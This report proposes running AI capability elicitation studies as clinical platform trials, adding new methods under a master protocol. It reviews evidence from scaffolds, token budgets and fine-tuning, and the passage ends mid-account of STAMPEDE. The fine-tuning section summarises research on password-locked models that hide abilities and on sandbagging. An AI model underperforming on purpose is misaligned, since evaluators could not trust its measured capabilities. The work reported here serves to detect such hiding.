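# Platform trials as a model for adding new elicitation methods during an AI capability evaluation

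## Elicitation methods, platform trials and how their parts correspond

A capability evaluation tests how much an AI model can do in some area, such as finding flaws in software or carrying out a long piece of research. Governments and AI developers use the results to judge what risks a model poses. The score depends on the model and on its setup, which includes its instructions, its tools and how long it may work. Evaluators call the work of choosing this setup elicitation. An elicitation method is any technique that an evaluator applies to a trained model to bring out more of its ability. One common kind is a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a procedure for working through a task.

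New elicitation methods appear often, and a large evaluation takes time. Suppose an evaluator is halfway through testing a model when another group publishes a better scaffold. The evaluator can ignore it and report a score that is already out of date. The evaluator can start again, which gives a clean comparison but discards the finished runs, and an even better scaffold may appear before the second attempt ends. Or the evaluator can add the scaffold to the current study. This takes little extra work, but the evaluator then has to decide what to compare the scaffold with and how many methods can be added before the study's conclusions become unreliable.

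Medical researchers face a similar problem when a promising drug appears while a trial of older drugs is still recruiting. One solution is a platform trial, in which treatments can enter and leave over time while sharing a control group.

### Elicitation and its main kinds

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual elicitation techniques. Evaluators can prompt the model to plan or to split a problem into parts. Tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access let it act and check its work. In repeated sampling, the model produces several answers and a procedure picks the best. A scaffold can lead the model through rounds of drafting and revision, and a multi-agent setup has several copies of the model criticise one another. Fine-tuning, which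 is further training on chosen examples, is the only one of these techniques that changes the model's weights (the numbers set during training).

Giving a model more computation is also an elicitation method. The protocol in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the model a larger token budget (more text to read and write while working), compacts its earlier work so that it still fits in the model's context, and lets the model resubmit its answer repeatedly.

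A low score under weak elicitation is poor evidence of what a model can do, because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to ability. It may refuse the task, type a command in a format that the tool does not accept, or submit its first answer with most of its budget unused. Sometimes a bug in the scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions. A little training or an afternoon of debugging removes failures like these. A genuine success therefore proves that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not do so in this setup. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a statement about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is a statement about a testing configuration.

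Elicitation can have a large effect on measured performance. AISI cites research in which it improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. *Frontier Lag* cites work by METR, an independent evaluator, in which changes in elicitation moved scores much more than changes of model version did on certain tasks that require a model to act over many steps. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, evaluations with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate what models can do as agents, and the underestimate is largest for newer models.

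A ceiling claim states that a model stays below a given score under every elicitation method tested. Its value depends on which methods were tested. AISI bases that choice on the malicious users it is concerned about, since they differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. A model that stays below the score when an amateur uses a good prompt may exceed it when a well-funded team runs many copies at once.

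Evaluators tune an elicitation method on development tasks and measure it on held-out tasks, which they keep back so that the method cannot fit the test. They also try to use a model snapshot, a version of the model whose weights do not change between runs. AISI warns that current methods transfer poorly across models and tasks. If a method's effect differs between models, statisticians would call this a method-by-model interaction, and the evaluator cannot apply a result from one model unchanged to another.

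### How a randomised trial works

A clinical trial compares groups of patients, called arms, that receive different treatments. The control arm receives the comparison treatment, such as a placebo or the care that patients would get anyway.

Platform trials assign patients to treatment arms at random. If doctors chose, they might give a new drug to the patients they thought strongest, which would make the drug look better than it is. FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, recommends randomisation because it removes systematic imbalances between arms, including imbalances in factors that nobody has measured. Random assignment still leaves accidental differences between arms, which the statistical analysis accounts for.

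The analysis starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the drug makes no difference. The statistician calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap between the arms at least as large as the one observed. If that probability is below a threshold fixed in advance, commonly 5%, the statistician rejects the null hypothesis. An ineffective drug will still sometimes pass this test, which is called a false positive. The pairwise error rate is the probability of a false positive when comparing one drug with the control. A trial of several drugs also has a family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive across all the comparisons.

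Power is the probability that a trial detects a real effect. Suppose 40% of patients recover on usual care and 55% would recover on the new drug. With 100 patients in each arm, a standard test at the 5% level detects the difference a little more than half the time. With 200, it does so about 85% of the time. Many trials aim for at least 80% power. A negative result from a small trial is therefore weak evidence that a drug does nothing, much as a low score from a poor scaffold is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

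### What a platform trial adds

An ordinary trial fixes its arms at the start, whereas a platform trial can add them later under a master protocol, the standing document that sets the rules for every comparison. According to the review *Platform trials*, the master protocol holds the common rules on entry, consent, randomisation, data collection and governance, and each new question gets its own appendix with rules that apply only to that question. Ferreyro, Patino and Ferreira (2026), in *Adaptive platform trials*, compare the arrangement to a football tournament in which every match uses the same stadium, weak teams are eliminated and new ones can join. Many platform trials are also adaptive, though Ferreyro and colleagues note that some are not. In an adaptive trial, interim results can stop an arm or shift patients towards promising ones under rules written beforehand.

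Sharing a control arm reduces the number of patients needed. With 100 patients per arm, testing three drugs takes 400 patients in one trial with a common control, compared with 600 in three separate trials. Because the control results enter every comparison, FDA suggests considering a control arm larger than any single drug arm. With n₀ patients on control and n on each drug, the uncertainty of one comparison grows with 1/n₀ + 1/n. For K drugs and a fixed total number of patients, that sum is smallest when n₀ is √K times n. In FDA's example, the ratio of control to drug arms changes from √2:1:1 to √3:1:1:1 when a third drug joins. A new patient then has about a 37% chance of landing in the control arm, compared with 50% in a trial that splits patients evenly between one drug and control.

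When an arm joins late, the control data fall into two groups: concurrent controls, gathered while the new arm was also open, and non-concurrent controls, gathered before it joined. Including the older results adds power without further data collection, but it exposes the comparison to drift, a change in outcomes over time that is unrelated to the arm being tested. The review *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* describes how drift can bias the estimate and inflate the false-positive rate.

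Three trials serve as examples throughout. STAMPEDE began in 2005 and randomised almost 12,000 participants over 18 years to test 11 prostate cancer interventions (Kuznetsova, Ross and colleagues, 2025, *Randomization in the age of platform trials*). RECOVERY, which the University of Oxford sponsors, randomised almost 50,000 participants between March 2020 and April 2024 and assessed 12 interventions. It found that dexamethasone helped patients in hospital with severe COVID-19 and that hydroxychloroquine did not. I-SPY 2, which the trial-design firm Berry Consultants classes as a platform trial, tests drugs that breast cancer patients take before surgery.

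### Earlier links between trials and AI

Researchers have already applied trial designs to AI in several ways, most often with the AI system as the treatment. Ferreyro and colleagues note that an AI decision-support tool could be one arm of a platform trial. *Adapting and Evaluating an AI-Based Chatbot Through Patient and Stakeholder Engagement* (Ma, Achiche and colleagues, 2024) sets out a master protocol for a family of health-information chatbots, each with its own substudy. The protocol plans no control groups, so it has the shared administration of a platform trial but not the comparison.

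The closest precedent is Fosset, Pensier and colleagues' *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (2026). They argue that the platform design "maps naturally to clinical AI evaluation", with each new model version entering as an arm and old versions retiring. They discuss predictive software, such as a sepsis alarm, evaluated by patients' outcomes, and say that large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) need a different evaluation approach. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also borrows from clinical science, offering 33 guidelines for studies of how AI changes the performance of human participants.

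Hu, Sandhu and Wasif (2026), in *PROMPT*, ran a trial of prompts that treated their parts like the ingredients of a pill. The model had to say which way E-shaped figures pointed, as on an optician's chart. One arm used a full prompt with an explicit rule for reading the figures. A second, like a placebo, kept the surrounding structure but left out the rule. A third used a plain, minimal prompt. The researchers fixed the prompts, hypotheses and decision rules in advance, and scored the answers without knowing which arm had produced them.

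A separate line of work uses the mathematics of multi-armed bandits, in which a player with limited pulls chooses among slot machines, or arms, that pay out at unknown rates. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has its own table of equivalents, in which a prompt is an arm, a query to the model is a pull and the score is the payout. One of its procedures splits the budget into equal phases, tries every surviving prompt equally often and discards the worse half after each phase, so sixteen prompts take four phases. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) cites the growing literature that has followed. But Shi and colleagues select from a pool that is complete before the selection starts, so their procedure has no way to add a prompt that someone invents during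 the third phase.

Nobody appears to have proposed running an elicitation study as a platform trial, with new methods added while it runs. The correspondences below are this report's own, and the closest earlier ones are from Fosset et al. and Shi et al.

### The correspondences

| Platform trial | Elicitation study | How well the row fits |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Elicitation method | Well, provided the method's builders stop adjusting it once it enters |
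| Usual care, in the control arm | Baseline: a fixed simple setup of the model | Well; an evaluator can freeze a baseline, whereas usual care changes as medicine does |
| Master protocol | Standing rules of the study | Well |
| Clinical outcome | Task success | Fairly; the same model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next |
| Patient | Task attempt | **Badly**: a patient usually receives one allocation, while a model can attempt a task again under every method |
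| Disease population | Task set | **Badly**: patients come from a population that exists anyway, while evaluators write or select their tasks |
| Human biology | Model snapshot | **Badly** over any long period, because developers replace models |
| Effect of each treatment | Highest score under any method | **Badly**: these are different quantities |

The correspondence in the patient row is inexact, but in a way that helps the evaluator. A doctor who gives someone drug A never learns how the same person would have fared at that moment on drug B, so trials assign patients to drugs at random. FDA's draft describes partial exceptions, in which patients may sometimes re-enrol for a second drug after a washout period, when the first leaves the body, or receive two drugs together in some designs. A model needs no washout. Hu and colleagues ran every prompt on every type of stimulus, in separate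 calls with no conversation history, so one attempt could not affect the next. They still randomised the order of the calls and spread them over about two weeks, in case the model service behaved oddly on a particular day. Randomisation in an evaluation therefore guards mostly against problems with timing and order, since the tasks can be identical in every arm.

Testing every method on the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues asked the model for the orientation of 64 mammogram images. The full prompt scored 73.4% and the version without the rule scored 59.4%. An analysis that ignored which image each answer belonged to gave a 95% interval for the difference of −3.1 to +29.7 percentage points. A later analysis that took account of the image gave +3.5 to +24.6. Some images were harder than others, and removing that variation narrowed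 the interval by about a third. Hu and colleagues had not planned the later analysis, so it is better evidence for the value of matching tasks than for the prompt.

The same freedom can mislead anyone who counts attempts as though they were patients. Ten attempts at one task are like ten readings from one patient, in that they provide much more information about that task than about the ability the task set is meant to represent. For this reason, Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes evaluation data as nested, with responses inside items and items inside tasks. A study of 20 tasks with 100 attempts at each has 2,000 results but, for many purposes, a sample of 20. Small sets are common where tasks are expensive. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* used only twelve tasks from the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and acknowledges as a limitation that single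 items could sway the pattern.

Repeated attempts matter for the outcome row. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries is qualitatively different from one that never succeeds, particularly if the task is dangerous and a user can keep trying. At a 1% success rate, ten attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, and a hundred will all fail about 37% of the time. Pilditch's software for ending evaluations early therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

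### Estimating an effect and estimating a maximum

The purpose of the study changes in the last row of the table. A trial estimates a difference. *Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends* (Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues, 2026) defines a treatment's effect as the average of Y(a) − Y(0) over a stated population, where Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have under treatment a and Y(0) the outcome under control. For an elicitation study, suppose μ₀ is the baseline's success rate on the task set and μ₁, …, μₖ are the rates under each of k methods. The effect of method 1 is then μ₁ − μ₀, but an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do is usually looking for the highest rate, max(μ₀, μ₁, …, μₖ).

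The E-shaped figures show how much the measured effect can depend on the control. The full prompt scored 98.6%, the version without the rule 50.1% and the plain prompt 74.8%. The effect is 48.5 points against the matched control, which is the version without the rule, but only 23.8 points against the plain prompt, because the structured prompt without its rule scored lower than even the minimal plain prompt. A researcher who wants to know why the prompt works therefore has to choose the comparison carefully. An evaluator who wants the highest score needs only the 98.6% result, which doesn't depend on the control.

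The consequences of errors also differ. Drug regulators have good reason to avoid false positives, which send useless medicines to patients. When an evaluator claims a ceiling on a model's capability, the worse mistake is generally to miss a method that works, because the evaluator then certifies a limit that someone else can exceed. On the mammograms, the hypothesis failed by trial standards because the rule's benefit of 14.1 points fell short of the 15 that Hu and colleagues had required in advance, and their planned interval included zero. An evaluator worried about what the model might do would still be unwise to report 59.4% as its limit on those grounds. Evaluators can also overestimate the limit, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

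Adding a drug to a platform trial doesn't change the true effects of the other drugs. Adding an elicitation method, however, can raise the maximum across methods and can never lower it, so a claim about a model's capability ceiling applies only to the methods tested so far. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes its own scores as a conservative lower bound because more elaborate strategies might do better.

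The maximum can mean either the score of the best single method or the share of tasks that at least one method solves, and an evaluator has to choose between them before the study starts. If two scaffolds each solve half the tasks, with no overlap, the best single method scores 50%, but a user who can try both on every task and recognise a correct answer gets 100%. The combined score suits a threat such as breaking into a computer, where success is obvious and failed attempts have few consequences. The single-method score is fairer where the user must settle on one method and cannot easily check the result. Under the combined score, a method that does no better than the baseline on average may still be worth including if it solves tasks that no other method has solved.

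## How much later methods have raised measured capability

To keep a study open to new methods, the evaluator has to keep the baseline running, hold back enough tasks and allow for a growing number of comparisons. This work is worthwhile only if later methods raise scores enough to change the study's conclusions. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that hold the model fixed and change only the method. Their results range from no measurable gain to a near doubling of the score.

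### The estimate of five to twenty times more training compute

AISI's statement that elicitation can match a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute appears to come from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which gives matching figures. The techniques it surveyed had been tested on different benchmarks, so Davidson and colleagues compared them using a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a technique, and a model without the technique would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, outscored the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training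 compute, so the gain was at least 20.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5 and some had a gain above 20, so the gains were not confined to a range from 5 to 20. One kind of fine-tuning had a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions but no gain on many other language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Some of the techniques also used far more computation. Having a second model rate 100 candidate solutions and submit the best had a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark, but running the model took about 200 times the usual computation.

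These estimates describe models from 2023 and earlier. One technique was to ask the model to think step by step, which current reasoning models do without being asked. More recent experiments mostly report the change in score on a fixed model, which is closer to what an evaluator needs.

### New scaffolds on a fixed model

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found almost no benefit from using Claude Code and Codex instead of METR's usual scaffolds. Both are popular commercial coding tools, which Anthropic and OpenAI optimised for their own models. METR normally uses simpler, general scaffolds: ReAct, a loop in which the model acts and then looks at the result, and Triframe, which generates several possible actions and takes the one the model rates highest. METR compared the scaffolds by time horizon, a measure of how long a task (in human working time) a model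 can complete. It tested Claude Opus 4.5 under both Claude Code and ReAct with a budget of 8 million tokens, and GPT-5 under both Codex and Triframe with 16 million.

METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the results to see how far chance could explain the differences. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget barely changed its result. One likely reason the commercial scaffolds did no better is that they are built for work with a person present. GPT-5 under Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

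Claude Code nearly doubled the same model's score on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the standard scaffold built by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard team. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the score rose to 78% when an outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, used Claude Code instead. The full run also cost less, at $87 compared with $169 for CORE-Agent, according to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. The team later raised the score to 95% by correcting grading errors and removing an impossible task, but these changes were unrelated to elicitation.

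The scores are consistent with a set of 45 tasks, and each scaffold had one run. Opus 4.5 therefore gained 16 tasks, which is hard to attribute to chance. The older Opus 4.1 scored lower with Claude Code, at 42% instead of 51%, but the difference is only four tasks. The team did not know why Opus 4.5 gained so much. It suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the newer models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions had helped weaker models but were now a hindrance.

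The METR and CORE-Bench results are compatible, because a gain depends on the baseline as well as on the new method. METR compared Claude Code with a scaffold that already suited the model and the tasks, whereas the baseline in the CORE-Bench comparison, CORE-Agent, apparently did not suit Opus 4.5.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested three scaffolds on each of five models, with hypotheses registered in advance. The first scaffold was ReAct, the second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a full plan before acting on it. Each model had three attempts at each of 139 general-assistant questions, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

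Starace's largest gap is 28 points, with Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These scores exclude runs that failed because of a software fault at the model's provider. If those runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap in either case. Extra computation is a less likely explanation, because ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt on the harder questions across the five models, while the other scaffolds averaged about 9 and 6 and wrote less text.

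Among coding scaffolds, the differences can be much smaller. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. Token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A new scaffold may therefore greatly change what a user spends on tokens while barely changing the highest score an evaluator can obtain.

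### Larger budgets for the same method

The evaluator can also keep the scaffold and let the model work for longer. AISI researchers did this with six models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They raised the token budget from the level that published evaluations typically use to a much higher one, with these average gains:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
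|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because published evaluations already use large budgets there. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a lower budget, 1 million tokens, and reports a gain of about 25% on the same benchmarks by 10 million. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference.

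Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam came from feedback. In half of the runs, the software reported whether each submitted answer was correct and let the model try again. The average gain was 15.5 points in those runs and 8.3 in the others. The higher figure is more relevant to threats such as computer break-ins, where success is obvious.

Larger token budgets have substantially raised measured capability in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI later estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' time horizon on such tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time.

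Evaluators can set a larger token budget from the first day of a study, so these gains are a reason to start with a generous budget or to record how the score rises with the number of tokens. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, the evaluator knows the result is too low without waiting for a new method. These gains alone are therefore not a reason to keep the study open.

### Fine-tuning

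Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with good technical staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successes as it practises tasks, to make one version of gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity.

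The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline. Most of the improvement came from ending the refusals and from access to a web browser. In cybersecurity, the fine-tuned version did slightly better on professional-level hacking challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. The released model had never refused these challenges, and browsing rarely helped with them, so there was no obvious problem for fine-tuning to fix.

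Wallace and colleagues tried several other methods on the hacking challenges. They trained the model on successful solutions from a stronger model, had it choose the best of several possible next steps, and sampled many complete attempts. They report that none of these methods added more than four points. They estimated from the curve for repeated attempts that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the challenges.

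Evaluators usually don't know how well a model could do, so they can't tell how much of its ability an elicitation method has missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding an ability on purpose. They trained a capable model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They used the model's score with the password as the measure of what it could do, then tested how much of that performance fine-tuning could recover without the password.

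The researchers tested code, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and multiple-choice questions. Where the model had to write a long answer, training on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one category of problem also recovered hidden performance on others. Poor examples worked less well, however many the researchers used. Training on a weaker model's answers raised the score above the weaker model's own, but not to the tested model's full ability. When good examples were unavailable but the researchers could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, as long as the available examples were not too poor.

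*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that a password lock may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises from a model's own goals or reasoning, so real models may be harder to unlock. Even if they are not, the dependence on good examples is a concern. In a dangerous field where an evaluator has few expert demonstrations, getting a better set halfway through the study could change the score substantially.

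### Separating a new method from a larger budget

Many reported gains come from methods that combine a new idea with more computation. Suppose five copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again, for a total of ten calls to the model. If the group does better than a single call, the improvement may come from the discussion or just from the extra attempts.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, writes the gain as the sum of two parts:

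p_A − p_G = [p_A − f(B)] + [f(B) − p_G]

Here p_A is the accuracy of the group, p_G is the accuracy of a single call, and f(B) is the best accuracy the model could reach with the group's budget B if no copy read another's work. The first bracket is the effect of working together and the second is the effect of more computation. Nobody can measure f(B) exactly, but any simple method that stays within the budget gives a lower limit for it.

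In one study that PACE reanalyses, a single call was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five copies was right 71.5% of the time, 4.5 points higher. A majority vote among the debaters' first answers, taken before they had read anything from each other, was right 74.7% of the time, about three points higher than the debate, and used less computation.

Across nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a group of agents beat a single model call and for which a repeated-sampling baseline was also available. In 53 of them, the group's advantage disappeared against that baseline. Extra computation may also explain the advantage in some of the other 70, because the baseline can still have a smaller computing budget than the group.

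A fair comparison can require a surprisingly large number of samples. With K agents, T rounds and agents who read only the previous round's messages, PACE calculates that the debate costs as much as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent samples, where r is the share of a sample's tokens that belongs to the answer and not the prompt. If prompts and answers are equally long, r is 0.5, and five agents who debate for two rounds use as many tokens as 20 independent samples.

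Several experiments have compared methods at equal budgets. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and five multi-agent designs the same budget of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% across four models and two benchmarks, and the best multi-agent design averaged 38.0%. Two multi-agent designs beat the single agent on one benchmark with Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 66% to 60%, but Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's visible reasoning did not reliably follow the requested budget. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) likewise found that a team scored only 1.5 points higher than one agent, well within the noise.

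Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason. The messages that agents exchange come from information that a single agent could have read directly, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than the original material. The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it reads. Dividing the work may still help when the material is long or full of distractions.

*EvoMAS* (2026) reports a gain that did not come from extra computation. Its method searches for a team of agents by repeatedly modifying and selecting designs. On a benchmark of real software bugs, the team it found solved 42.7% of the tasks with 29 million tokens, while picking the best of many separate attempts solved 37.8% with 40 million. A single agent did not improve when it was allowed to loop until it had used as many tokens as the team.

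Whether a high score came from a clever idea or from more tokens matters when deciding whether to keep a study open. If most of the gain from new methods comes from more computation, an evaluator can capture much of it at the start by giving a simple method a large budget. The distinction doesn't matter for a ceiling claim, since an attacker can use either a clever idea or more tokens.

### When an open protocol is worth its cost

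Researchers tend to publish new methods that work, and the largest gap in a study of several scaffolds is partly luck, so nobody can estimate from these studies how often a new method will matter. The results do suggest that small gains are common when the baseline is already good, and that large gains come from removing an obstacle, such as a refusal, a missing tool or a scaffold that does not suit the model.

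An average would hide this pattern and make new methods seem safe to ignore. If nine new methods each add 1 point and a tenth adds 30, the average gain is 3.9 points. But if each new method independently has a one in ten chance of a large gain, there is about a 47% chance that at least one of the next six will produce one.

Whether a better method changes an evaluation's conclusion depends on how close the score is to the threshold. Suppose an evaluator wants to claim that a model stays below 50% on a set of dangerous tasks. If the model scores 20%, the claim survives a gain of 8 points, but a gain of 36 points, like the one on CORE-Bench, would raise the score to 56% and refute it. If the model scores 45%, the 8-point gain would also refute the claim. If it scores 60%, the claim is already false, and a better method can only confirm that.

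The cost of adding a method varies even more than the gain. At AISI's average of about $10 per run with a 50-million-token limit, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost around $3,550. The labour can cost more. Starace notes that METR once spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time tuning scaffolds for two models. Fine-tuning on the scale OpenAI imagined for its attacker would cost millions of dollars. An evaluator could reasonably accept new scaffolds throughout a study but add a new fine-tuning method only with a specific reason to expect a large gain.

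The case for keeping a study open to new methods is strongest when the evaluator cannot tell whether the baseline is good. The CORE-Bench team had built its scaffold for that benchmark and used it to compare many models, and Opus 4.5's score of 42% gave no sign that the scaffold was holding the model back. Someone outside the team discovered the problem by trying a different scaffold. Extending a study is unlikely to add much if the evaluator has already tried several quite different methods with large budgets and the scores have stopped rising well below the threshold. But closing a study that rests on one scaffold and one budget could leave a serious underestimate in place.

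## Writing the protocol and admitting a new method

An evaluator who keeps a study open to new methods needs a master protocol and a short appendix for each one added, as in a platform trial. A trial's core protocol and statistical appendix should ideally never change, according to *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*. The intensive care trial *INCEPT* publishes every approved version of its core protocol and appendices on its website.

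The master protocol should also state from the start that evaluators may add methods later. *Practical guidance for running late-phase platform protocols for clinical trials*, which draws on the experience of UK trials units, recommends this so that investigators can add a comparison by amending the protocol. Evaluators don't need a regulator's permission, but the statement still helps them answer anyone who suspects they added a method because they disliked the earlier results.

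### What to fix before the first run

METR (2024) published an example protocol for testing whether a model could do serious harm by acting on its own. METR wanted AI developers to be able to commit to the test in advance, so it specified the tasks, a token budget for each task, the number of runs and the scoring. The computing budget for a task is at least twice the cost of paying a person to do it.

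METR also has a rule for unclear results. Suppose a developer must be 95% confident that a model is below a danger threshold, but after one run of every task the margin of error still includes the threshold. The developer must then either run all the tasks again, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. An open study particularly needs such a rule, because an evaluator could otherwise admit or refuse methods after an unclear result until the answer suited them.

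NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, separates how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator grades them. The grading should always be the same, but prompts and settings may vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do. In an elicitation study, grading therefore belongs in the master protocol, and prompts and settings belong in the appendices. The other items divide as follows:

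| Item | Master protocol, before the first run | Appendix for each new method |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Split between development and held-out tasks | Development tasks that the builders used |
| Scoring | Grader, marking scheme and way of combining scores | None |
| Model | Snapshot, provider and settings for running it | Any fine-tuning, and any second model that the method calls |
| Baseline | Complete setup, including prompt and tools | Date when the method opens, so that later baseline runs count as concurrent controls |
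| Budget | Tokens and attempts per task | Expected cost per attempt |
| Decision | Threshold, and the rule for an unclear result | Expected gain, and the reason for expecting it |
| Interim results | Who may see them, and when | Names of the builders, who may not |

NAAIMES suggests using two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement. On a set of 71 hacking tasks like AISI's, that would leave 14 to 21 held-out tasks. With 21 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way, which is too wide to compare several methods. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. An open study should probably hold back at least half of its tasks, since every method that joins will be measured on them.

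The model's name alone does not specify the snapshot. NAAIMES warns that two providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that answers vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. It advises evaluators to record the provider, the exact version of the code and all the settings.

An evaluation team is more likely to leave out the rule on interim results than any other. In STAMPEDE, an independent committee reviews the accumulating data and decides what, if anything, to show the steering committee that oversees the investigators. An interim analysis starts when the control arm reaches a set number of events, such as relapses or deaths, so the investigators can predict its date without learning how the other arms are doing. Before the first analysis, the two committees met to discuss hypothetical results and how they would respond to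 each.

An evaluation team could give this job to one colleague who builds no methods and has no vote on admitting them. This separation matters because, as METR notes, a developer who revises an evaluation after a model crosses a threshold may be under intense pressure to design the new test so that it gives the desired result. Admission decisions are open to the same pressure, because a developer whose model is three points below a threshold has a reason to refuse a strong scaffold. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a procedure for planning AI evaluations, recommends submitting the protocol to a time-stamped repository, so evaluators can show that they set their rules before they had results.

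### A single protocol or a modular one

STAMPEDE has a single protocol. Its investigators edit the relevant sections whenever an arm joins, and cut back the details of arms that have closed. FOCUS4, a colorectal cancer trial run by the same unit, has a protocol made up of a master document and a module for each comparison. Schiavone, Bathia and colleagues (2019), in *This is a platform alteration*, describe the problems of managing both. The modules suited hospitals that took part in only some of the comparisons, but the FOCUS4 team found it hard to keep the documents consistent. The ethics committee turned down the first application because of the protocol's structure. The team resubmitted it with more emphasis on FOCUS4 being one trial, and used the word "comparison" for its parts throughout.

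*Practical guidance* treats the single protocol as the default, especially when investigators expect few new arms. It favours modules when some hospitals will not take part in every arm, or when the questions or diseases are quite separate. *Operational complexity versus design efficiency*, by the plasmaMATCH breast cancer trial team, adds that modules make it easier to keep one drug company's secrets from another. The team still used a single protocol, which requires fewer regulatory applications.

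A modular protocol seems the better choice for an elicitation study, which doesn't have regulatory applications to save and may add many methods from different groups, some of whom will want to keep their scaffolds private. To keep the documents consistent, the evaluator can use the version numbers that NAAIMES recommends for evaluations. Adding a method would change version 1.0 to 1.1, while changing the scoring or the held-out tasks would make it 2.0, so readers would know not to compare its results with those from version 1.

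### How STAMPEDE added abiraterone

STAMPEDE opened in October 2005 for men starting long-term hormone therapy for prostate cancer, with a control arm and five research arms. Abiraterone blocks an enzyme that helps prostate tumours make their own male hormones. In early 2010 the manufacturer, Janssen, was still testing it in men with late-stage disease. The STAMPEDE investigators thought it might help more if men took it from the start of hormone therapy.

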